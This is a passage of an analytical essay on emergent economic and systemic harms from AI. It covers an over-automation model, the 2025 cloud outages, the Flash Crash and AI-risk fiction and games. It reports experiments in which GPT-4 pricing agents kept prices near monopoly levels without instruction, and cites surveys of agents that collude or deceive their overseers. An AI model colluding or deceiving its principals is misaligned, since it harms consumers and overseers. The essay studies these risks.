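αᴺᴱ − αᶜᴼ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

These formulas hold as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. With the values in the table, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms would all do best if each automated 35%. Workers' income falls to about 55% of its original level, compared with 76% if firms automated 35%. The firms' profit per task is $1.63 higher than with no automation, but it would be $6.13 higher if they automated 35%.

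In this illustration, the firms still gain from AI, although they waste almost three quarters of what they could have gained. They are worse off than before AI only if they automate more than twice the best share. Falk and Tsoukalas write that over-automation harms both workers and owners. This is true compared with the cooperative optimum, but not always compared with the world before AI.

They also deliberately set a low standard, since their optimum is the best outcome for owners alone. If a planner gave workers' income a weight of 0.3 and profits a weight of 0.7, the best share to automate would fall from 35% to 5%.

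### When it becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

The ten-firm example is the limiting case in which integration costs nothing (*k* = 0). A firm then automates either everything or nothing, and it automates everything if *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*. In the example ℓ/*s* is 50/30, or about 1.7, so two firms are enough. If *s* is also smaller than ℓ, every firm ends up with less than it started with. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

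That second condition is hard to meet when AI is cheap. With the table's values for λ and η, AI would have to cost more than 65% as much as the worker. The AI agent in the Citrini memo costs about 1% as much as the product manager it replaces. At that price, and with no integration costs, automating everything would also be best for the firms as a group, unless workers would have spent nearly all their lost wages in the sector and recovered almost none of that income. The workers would still lose, but the firms wouldn't be in a trap.

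### A tax on each automated task

The remedy follows from the formula for the gap. A firm already bears ℓ/*N* of the loss that it causes, so a tax of

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

on each automated task makes it pay for the rest. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and the toll on Braess's road is another example. In the ten-firm case the tax is 45, which turns a firm's gain of 25 into a loss of 20, and nobody automates. With the table's values it is $30, and firms stop at 35%.

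The tax doesn't have to be exact to help. A tax of only $15 would halve the excess automation and recover three quarters of the lost profit, because the loss grows with the square of the excess.

Firms might still oppose the tax because, at the optimum, they would pay an average of $10.50 per task, while jointly automating less would raise their profits by only $4.50. Falk and Tsoukalas show that returning all the revenue to firms in equal amounts gives them the full cooperative profit but leaves nothing for displaced workers. By the same figures, the government could return $6 and spend $4.50 on the workers without leaving firms worse off than without the tax.

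Most of the other remedies that Falk and Tsoukalas test fail because a firm still gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm automates, so in the ten-firm example a firm still gains 25 by automating. A 40% tax on profits only reduces that gain to 15.

Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, because some of the money returns to the firms as sales. But even if workers received all the profits, firms in the illustration would still automate 61% of their tasks, down from 65%. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only seven cents in sales.

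Retraining does more to narrow the gap. If displaced workers recovered 65% of their lost wages instead of 30%, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15. Firms would automate slightly more than before, but more of that automation would be worthwhile. If workers recovered all their lost wages, the gap would close. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas don't expect this, because workers who lost their jobs in the past typically suffered large and lasting income losses.

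In one version of the abstract, "only" a Pigouvian tax can eliminate the excess. The version that Ganz quotes omits "only", which is more accurate because full recovery of wages would also eliminate it.

Finally, the firms could agree to hold back. In the ten-firm example, a pact of seven would leave its members 15 worse off than if nobody automated, which is better than the 20 they lose without a pact. But any member could gain 25 by breaking it, and the others would struggle to notice because they can't see how a rival organises its work. Critch's boards faced the same difficulty when each wanted the others to keep supervising their automated chief executives. Unlike rivals, a government can demand payroll and purchasing records.

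Scott Santens, who advocates basic income, accepts the tax but disputes Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion about basic income. They say their result covers only an unconditional payment. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) proposes letting companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. In the model, payments to displaced workers replace lost spending directly, whereas lower prices leave total spending unchanged because spending depends on people's incomes.

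Automated tasks would be hard to measure in practice. Some American proposals would instead tax tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. This is a poor substitute because a token that helps a worker would be taxed the same as one that replaces her. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also argues against taxing tokens. In its simulation, a tax on robots is hard to avoid because they are physical machines, while money paid for AI can leave the country as a licence fee. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest international agreements or border charges like those in climate policy.

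### Where does the saved money go?

The weakest assumption is that money saved on wages never returns as spending. Citadel Securities made a similar objection to the Citrini memo, pointing out that profits are spent too. Falk and Tsoukalas test this assumption by letting owners spend part of their profits in the sector. If owners spend half, firms in the illustration still automate 61% of their tasks, far above the best share of 35%. In the ten-firm case, each firm's loss grows from 20 to 33 if owners spend 40% of their profits in the market, because profits fall when everyone automates and owners also have less to spend.

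This defence is weaker than it looks, because the model still treats some of the money as lost. It assumes that nobody receives what firms spend on integrating AI, although in reality that money pays engineers and consultants. If they also spent half of it in the sector, the sector's sales wouldn't fall and the gap in the illustration would disappear. If the companies that supply the AI spent money there as well, each group would need to spend only 35% of what it received.

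The size of the sector matters for the same reason. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for the effect in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but people who lose jobs in customer support were never major buyers of it. If workers spent only 2% of their wages on what their industry sells, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to about one. λ can be as high as 0.5 only if the "sector" is a large part of the consumer economy, and then owners, engineers and AI suppliers also spend much of their money there.

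Falk and Tsoukalas believe the problem would be larger in a model with many sectors, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. They are right that each firm would bear even less of the harm it causes. But owners and suppliers also spend across all industries, so the overall problem could be larger or smaller.

Some other models assume nearly the opposite. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the number of workers is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation moves tasks to machines and income from workers to owners without causing unemployment. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) drops the assumption that all workers are alike. Automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers and sharply raises that of high-skilled workers, who benefit from it as firms do. These effects have several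 causes, and the paper includes a warning against attributing them to lost demand alone. A tax on automation might therefore be justified or harmful for reasons that don't appear in Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

### Falling prices, falling wages and better AI

The economist Brian Albrecht makes a different objection to the Citrini memo in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. Citrini described a spiral with no natural brake, but Albrecht argues that prices are the brake, because when supply grows, prices fall and people buy more.

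Falk and Tsoukalas's model already contains this brake. The firms complete the same number of tasks, so they produce as much as before, and prices fall until customers buy all of it. Profits still suffer because the firms receive less money for the same goods, but the model overstates the harm to living standards. If spending and prices both fall by 20%, a dollar buys 25% more, and the model includes the sellers' loss but not the buyers' gain. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this problem when they discuss more productive AI, but it also applies to their basic result. Cheaper goods, however, do little for someone who has lost most of her wages and still has a mortgage to pay.

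Falling wages can also limit automation. As displaced workers look for jobs, wages fall and firms save less by automating. In a numerical example by Falk and Tsoukalas, this lowers the share that firms automate from 65% to 44% and the best share from 35% to 26%. The gap between the two shares closes completely only when wages have fallen almost to the cost of AI.

More productive AI widens the gap. Each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but they all do the same, so no firm's market share grows. The tax then has to be higher than ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) to discourage this as well.

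Letting firms freely enter and leave the market doesn't help either. Whenever there are more than ℓ/*s* firms, they still automate too much, and because a basic income raises sales, it may attract new firms and widen the gap slightly. Without integration costs, the threat of automation can even protect existing firms, because no new firm enters if its arrival would cause the whole market to automate and leave profits too low to cover the cost of entry.

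### A version in which expectations matter

In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, a firm automates the same share whatever its rivals do, so the model has no reinforcing feedback and no spiral like the one in the Citrini memo. They call the process an arms race, which is misleading because each side in an arms race builds more weapons when the other does.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a reply to their model, adds this feedback by treating a human team as a fixed cost and AI as a cost that rises with use. Suppose a team costs 100 a month and AI costs 2 per order. A firm with 60 orders a month would pay 120 for AI, so it keeps the team. If layoffs at other firms cut its orders to 40, AI would cost only 80, and the firm would replace its team. Its layoffs would then reduce sales at other firms.

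The same economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one where most firms keep their teams and one where most don't. Falk and Tsoukalas's result is the special case in which lost sales are never large enough to change which option is cheaper.

The difference matters for policy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back isn't credible because a firm always does better by breaking it. If firms prefer to keep their teams as long as others do, a credible assurance that others will might be enough to prevent layoffs. In that case, a scenario like the Citrini memo could also help cause the layoffs it describes if enough managers believed it, whereas it couldn't change any firm's decision in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Nobody has yet shown which of the two models fits real companies better.

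### Conditions a story doesn't state

Falk and Tsoukalas's model provides a way to calculate how much competition is too much, which the Production Web and the Citrini memo do not. In the model, firms automate too much if there are more than ℓ/*s* of them, displaced workers don't recover all their wages, and the money saved isn't spent in the same market. This also requires that AI not be so cheap that automating everything is best for the firms anyway. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of these conditions fails, and much of the disagreement is about measuring λ, η and how much of the savings people spend.

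The model achieves this clarity by leaving out most of the events in the Citrini memo. It covers a single period, so it has no loan defaults, falling house prices or second round of layoffs. It can't be used to predict when a crisis might start or whether a government would respond in time.

Under the model, falling profits in industries that are laying off many workers would be a sign that firms are destroying their own demand, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March that layoffs had not yet reached the scale and speed at which this would show, and they describe a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis under way. The layoffs that American companies had blamed on AI by October 2026 were still far too few to test the model.

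## Two short stories compared with recorded failures

Two short stories from 2025 are easier to compare with real events than Falk and Tsoukalas's model is, because they are based largely on failures that had already happened. In one, AI agents that work as intended bring much of the world to a halt within days. In the other, AI that works badly spreads for years because it is cheap and people overrate it.

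### The Great Agentic Cascade

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, by the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025), opens with a disaster in July 2028. The security expert Bruce Schneier republished the article on his site. According to *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"* on that site, Bloomberg first published it on 24 November 2025.

The story starts with a minor bug at a provider that many large internet services use to manage their traffic. Many companies have AI agents that rent servers from another cloud firm when their main one fails, and now all these agents do so at once. AI agents at the other cloud firms treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Companies with their own servers switch to them. Demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts.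 Millions of self-driving cars that depend on the cloud pull over, and ambulances and fire engines get stuck behind them.

Meanwhile, millions of small investors have set up agents to exploit unusual market movements, and the agents' strategies react to one another. Hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars. Some order returns only after a temporary shutdown of all markets and a huge effort by IT staff.

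Most of the steps are precautions a careful engineer would want. A company has backup servers, a cloud firm blocks attacks, a utility protects its grid, and a car stops when it loses its connection. Each is a balancing feedback that protects one system but pushes the problem onto the next. The harm is therefore an externality, as on Braess's road, except that here it moves from one industry to another.

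Lichfield calls the story fiction, expects experts to quibble with the details, and gives no probability. He claims that the main danger of AI agents is a cascade in which each agent does "exactly what it's meant to", and that no government is prepared for one.

### Two outages in the autumn of 2025

Lichfield modelled the first step on two real outages. One began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes interfered with each other. Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and find it through a list of network addresses. Three copies of a program update this list independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

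That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its update was newer than the current one, but before it finished, a second copy installed a much newer update. The slow copy then overwrote the newer update with its old one. The second copy, which was clearing out old updates, deleted that old one. This left the list empty, and none of the copies could repair it.

Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., which fixed the original fault, but the 14½-hour outage continued for about another 12 hours, until 2:20 p.m. Physical servers had lost contact with the system that manages them and had to register again. So many needed to register that their registrations expired before the system could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers ended this problem by limiting incoming requests and restarting machines. Later, automatic health checks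 tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, and removed working equipment from service because it appeared faulty. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

This is a good precedent for the start of Lichfield's story and for his idea that precautions can spread a failure. But AI agents played no part in it, and most of the damage stayed within one region of one company. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. Having somewhere else to go helped in 2025, but it spreads the failure in the story. The outcome depends on how much spare capacity the other providers have and how many customers move at once, and Lichfield doesn't estimate either.

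The other outage was at Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The software that read the file couldn't handle the larger size and crashed. A new version of the file went out every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time. On an older version of the software, every visitor got a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots turned away real people.

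The second step of the story therefore has two partial precedents: staff mistook a fault for an attack, and automatic rules blocked legitimate traffic. But the fault was in the staff's own network, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble started. It is a modest extrapolation to suppose that one cloud firm's agents would mistake another firm's stranded customers for attackers.

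Neither outage is evidence about the blackouts or the stranded cars. Lichfield's explanation for the blackouts is also incomplete. When a company moves its work from the cloud to its own servers, it uses more electricity in one place and the cloud firm uses less in another. That could overload a local grid, but blackouts on the scale of his story would need a further cause.

### How a five-second pause stopped a crash

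The market turmoil in the story has a closer precedent. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied it in *The Flash Crash*, using records that showed which account made each trade in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500, and they also quote the official report by two US regulators.

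At 2:32 p.m. a large fund started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the official report, the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time. This time it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

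High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon started passing them to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded 27,000 contracts in one burst but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading made the market look busy, and the fund's algorithm sold more when the market was busy, so the programs reinforced each other's activity while each followed its instructions. For instance, if fast traders pass 10,000 contracts around in a minute, an algorithm with a 9% target sells another 900 in the next minute, although nobody new wants to own them.

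By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders were left. Terrence Duffy (2010), who ran the company that owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price then fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, which automatically triggered a five-second pause in trading. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes.

The pause probably caused much of the recovery. Prices began rising while the fund's algorithm was still selling, which it did until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave people time to enter new orders. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

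The pause applied only to the E-mini, though, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. An official committee later judged that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Nothing had happened in those 13 minutes on 6 May to make American companies 5% less valuable, so buyers had a good reason to come back.

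In Lichfield's story, a shutdown also calms the markets, but only after days of chaos. Stopping the failure in the other industries too would be harder. An exchange controls every trade in its own contract, and few people suffer if they can't trade for five seconds. AWS could slow down requests to its own machines. Nobody has similar control over rival cloud firms, power grids and cars together, and for a grid or an ambulance service, a pause would itself be an emergency.

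### Pricing software that keeps prices high

Lichfield also worries that agents could "inadvertently collude". Researchers have much better evidence for such collusion than for cascades, because they can measure it in real markets and reproduce it in experiments.

Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations around the time many of them probably started using pricing software. They couldn't see which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways, such as facing growing demand. To allow for this, the economists used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect local conditions.

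Profit margins rose by 9% on average, and only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rise only if all three adopt. The study is the best example here of emergent harm in a real market, because no station's decision caused the increase alone.

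A 28% higher margin raises the price drivers pay by a smaller percentage. If a station keeps 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.60, the higher margin adds less than 2% to the price.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether chatbots would do something similar by putting two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't communicate in any other way. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

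In the basic version, each product costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

*q*₁ = 100·*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. If each firm simply chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and earn 22 per round. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 from each. Suppose both charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66. It earns 41 in that round, a gain of 7. But if its rival responds and both end up at 1.47, it earns 11 less than before in every later round. A firm that expects a response therefore has good reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

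Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices were above the competitive level with both. One set included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. The other included a reminder that profit mattered most, and this small change led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The main findings also held when the two agents had different instructions and when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

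The agents also wrote plans for the next round, which helped to explain their prices. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the plans alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

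A shopkeeper would struggle to avoid this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

Other experiments show that high prices are common but not inevitable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used algorithms that learn by trial and error. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned to respond to price cuts in a way that made cutting unprofitable. They could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, which would take almost six years at one price an hour. Chatbots that need only a few hundred rounds are therefore a more practical concern. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) tested chatbots in a market with identical products, where sellers have an especially strong incentive to undercut each other. Agents that faced copies of themselves settled near the competitive price in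 some set-ups and kept prices well above it in others.

Most of these studies also have only two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in experiments with people. Extending the results to Lichfield's millions of agents would therefore require further evidence.

The pricing effect is also harder to notice than the cascade. A sudden fall in prices can trigger an automatic pause in trading, but a slightly higher margin at a petrol station triggers no alert. Assad and her colleagues needed data from many stations to detect the effect.

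### Experiments with larger groups

Evidence about larger groups of agents is thinner. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* describes a 2025 experiment in which thousands of AI agents chatted with each other and formed echo chambers, as people do. The experiment shows that a group can develop habits nobody designed, but its agents only talked, so they couldn't cause a blackout.

Lichfield relies mainly on a 2025 report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together. He considers it probably the most comprehensive survey of the subject. By his account, it covers studies in which agents collude, deceive the people in charge of them, enter arms races and spread misinformation. Because the agents in his story behave well and those in the studies mostly behave badly, the studies support his general worry more than his particular plot.

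Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to it. They warn that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One of their six types of failure is monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. This could make Lichfield's second step more likely. If every cloud firm used the same model to detect attacks, they might all lock out the same customers at once, while if they used different models, some would probably still let those customers in. However, Reid and colleagues consider only agents within one organisation, which can test them together and change them. In the story, the agents belong to thousands of companies.

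Lichfield suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results, and he proposes a universal ID for agents. An ID would help in his story, because a cloud firm that could recognise another firm's customers would have less reason to treat them as attackers. An ID would not relieve a real shortage of servers.

### What the precedents say about the whole chain

Each precedent makes one step of the story more believable. But the story also needs each step to set off the next, which is a much stronger claim. Either of the two outages of 2025 could have started such a cascade. Both caused widespread disruption, but neither led to days of chaos across power, traffic and markets. Two cases are too few to settle much, particularly as companies had handed far fewer decisions to AI agents in 2025 than they have in Lichfield's 2028.

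But the story does not depend on every step, so the conjunction rule counts less against it. An outage that locked companies out of every large cloud firm could upset markets directly, even if the power stayed on and the cars kept moving. This shorter version is much more plausible than the full one, and most of its parts have precedents. The least certain part is the spread of the failure from one cloud firm to the next, which companies could test by simulating a sudden rush of customers from a rival.

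### Slopworld 2035

In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published the short story "Slopworld 2035" on the Effective Altruism Forum. The trouble in the story is that AI isn't good enough, which reverses the usual premise of stories about AI disaster.

In one story, a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. Thom, a property developer, uses it to design a block of flats. The chatbot only fills in a form, which a simple program uses to assemble ready-made rooms. When a customer gets frustrated, poorly paid workers in India secretly take over. The design leaves out a boiler room, so a ground-floor flat has to be converted into one at great expense, and the finished building overheats in summer and grows mould. Thom still makes more money than he would have with a human architect, because the design was cheap. Vastum loses money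 on every job, but its investors expect the AI to improve. The tenants have to live with the heat and mould, because in a housing shortage they have nowhere better to go.

The same thing then happens in medicine, teaching and science. When experts object, companies dismiss them as people protecting their jobs. Plane crashes increase after most air traffic controllers lose their jobs, and blackouts increase after the specialists who ran the electricity market are gone. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

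titotal follows the story with a long list of its ingredients, with a source for each, then assesses the scenario and calls it very unlikely. This method is better than Lichfield's because readers can check each worry without accepting the plot. titotal also warns that readers of fiction tend to suspend disbelief, and that a story has to present one outcome as if it were certain.

The early steps have good precedents. Cruise presented its robotaxis as fully self-driving, but remote staff had to step in every four to five miles. In Amazon's supposedly automated shops, workers in India reviewed 70% of transactions. A translator whom titotal knows is paid the lower "proofreading" rate for correcting machine translations, although the work takes nearly as long as translating from scratch. In each case a company gained by passing off human work as the machine's or by paying less for it.

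In several of the examples, people also corrected the mistake. An American eating disorder charity announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, but the chatbot advised people to lose weight and soon went offline. Lawyers who filed documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented got into trouble. The list is therefore evidence of balancing feedback as well as misuse. For the story to continue, titotal has to remove that feedback, so governments waive building rules and liability, and technology companies gain control of most of the media. titotal admits that the scenario needs an extreme shift of power to a few rich people, and expects that without it the public would force through regulation long before the end.

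Some of the evidence is also out of date. titotal cited the poor results of early 2025 models on difficult mathematics, and AI has since become extremely good at it. But the argument depends on the gap between what AI can do and what buyers believe it can do, and that gap could persist as AI improves. Better AI might even widen the gap in some jobs, because people check a system less carefully once it is usually right.

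The final step has the weakest support. titotal's military examples include an Israeli system that selects targets with human approval, and a deal between OpenAI and American national laboratories that work on nuclear security. titotal accepts that both are a long way from letting a chatbot launch missiles. A developer like Thom can profit from a bad building because other people live in it, but the officials who connect an unreliable warning system to nuclear weapons would be among its victims. The story's ending therefore lacks the incentive that drives its first half, and relies on officials who believe that the system works.

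## Role-play and storytelling exercises

Group exercises are attractive for studying emergent harm because nobody controls every decision in the scenario. In "Slopworld 2035", by contrast, titotal could simply write that officials connected an unreliable warning system to nuclear weapons. If other people had played the officials, they might have refused, and the story would have needed a reason for them to agree or a different ending.

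### Avin's case for role-play

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compares the main ways of thinking about where AI might lead, from novels and expert surveys to video games. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, sees four problems with fiction:

- Writers have to entertain, so they favour extremes and avoid complexity.
- They tend to give AI a body, because a robot is easier to picture than a computer network.
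- The most popular stories represent few points of view.
- Authors pay no price for misleading people about the future.

The second problem matters most for emergent harm, because a thousand pricing programs that keep petrol expensive are hard to cast as a villain. The Production Web and the Citrini memo avoid this problem but not the others. Citrini needed subscribers, and Christiano drew on the stories of a single community.

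Experts who write about the future from within one discipline know more facts, but Avin thinks their predictions do badly too, partly because they overlook feedback. An economist writing about layoffs may forget that voters will react. In a role-play, whoever plays the government is likely to remind them. Avin concludes that realistic role-play deserves more attention, but warns that it relies heavily on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill.

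Avin compares the methods but does not test which produces better scenarios. Some of his complaints about fiction also apply to games, which have to keep players interested. He was already developing a game of this kind, so he was not a neutral judge.

### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of that game, Intelligence Rising, and what happened when people played it. The players compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

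Each turn represents two years and goes roughly as follows.

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It doesn't know what the others are choosing, and it can keep its own choices secret.
3. The facilitator decides what comes of all these choices at once. This depends on each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often on a roll of the dice.
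4. The facilitator tells the teams what has happened. New AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation, and global stability falls if nobody deals with them.

A team that reaches the top level of AI research can deploy its system, and a dice roll then determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding disaster is 80% with one system but only 51% (0.8³) with three. Each team that deploys therefore puts all the others at risk, which is an externality.

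### What happened in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. The players included students, researchers, and staff of AI companies and insurers.

When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but put off their own safety work until the end. Governments mostly reacted to existing problems, and some were still working on disinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

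Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare and fragile. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator asked each one privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

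In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

This is emergent harm, since no team wants a war or an unsafe machine but each has a reason to hurry. Critch had to assume that the companies in the Production Web would keep competing, whereas these players were free to stop. Many of them already worried about AI, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where such worries are common. One might therefore expect the players to be more careful than real executives.

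However, a game lasts an afternoon and nobody gets hurt, and players who have spent over four hours building a machine probably want to see what it does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that some games went well because players paused before reaching the most advanced level. The result therefore shows only that players rarely hold back at the last moment.

The harm in these games comes from a handful of powerful rivals. The designers added other teams in early versions, but those that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had little to do and rarely affected the outcome. Leaving them out is reasonable in a game about a race, but it also removes the customers, workers and ordinary firms whose separate decisions cause the crisis in the Citrini memo. People make all the important decisions in this game, and AI is mainly something they compete for and use against each other.

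### How much the designers decided in advance

Some of the recurring patterns come partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is less informative than it looks. The rules did allow governments to act early, but players seldom chose to.

One could measure how much the rules matter by changing them. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on how to govern AI, but they excluded the games that used it from their analysis. If governments did much better in those games, the old pattern would reflect the rules more than it reflects governments.

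The designers also chose the pace of AI progress. They set it faster than they expected real progress to be, partly so that players would take rapid progress seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They now think this pace was more accurate than their own forecasts. An error in the assumed pace would have affected every game in the same way.

The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. To reduce bias, each first listed his lessons alone, and a researcher who had not run any games then helped them sort the lists into groups. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

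The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America. This matters particularly for the reported finding that China's government acted more consistently than America's and did more to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the game can show only how these players imagined Chinese leaders would behave. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

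Playing more games solves only some of these problems. If 40 independent teams could delay and none did, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of similar teams would delay under the same rules. Another 40 teams with the same result would lower this to about 4%. Even a thousand would not show whether a real company would face the same choice with the same rewards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to design and run their own games, which would help more because those games would start from different assumptions.

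### Stories about one patient at a time

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, tested whether stories help people think of a wider range of harms. They recruited 45 people, most with a technical background, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. After a tutorial, everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that explains what an AI system is for and what could go wrong with it. They had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of the system.

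The first group did this without further preparation. The second read two short stories about the system beforehand, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one. The third discussed such stories for about 15 minutes in an online room where every other participant was a chatbot playing a moderator or an expert, such as a doctor.

A language model wrote the stories. In one, a student hides suicidal thoughts behind a smile during an online therapy session. An AI system that judges depression from facial expressions reports a low risk. The therapist trusts the report, doesn't ask about suicide and gives the student advice on time management.

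Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers of type *i*. If all the answers are of one type, *H* is 0. If they are spread evenly over *n* types, *H* is log₂ *n*, so 2 to the power of *H* is the number of equally common types that would produce the same *H*.

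| | No story | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy, *H* | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
| Equally common types (2 to the power of *H*) | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Harms to society as a whole | 0 | 0 | 3 |

People in all three groups named four or five harms each on average, so the stories made the answers more varied but not much more numerous. In the group without stories, 79% of the answers were about damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, or loss of privacy.

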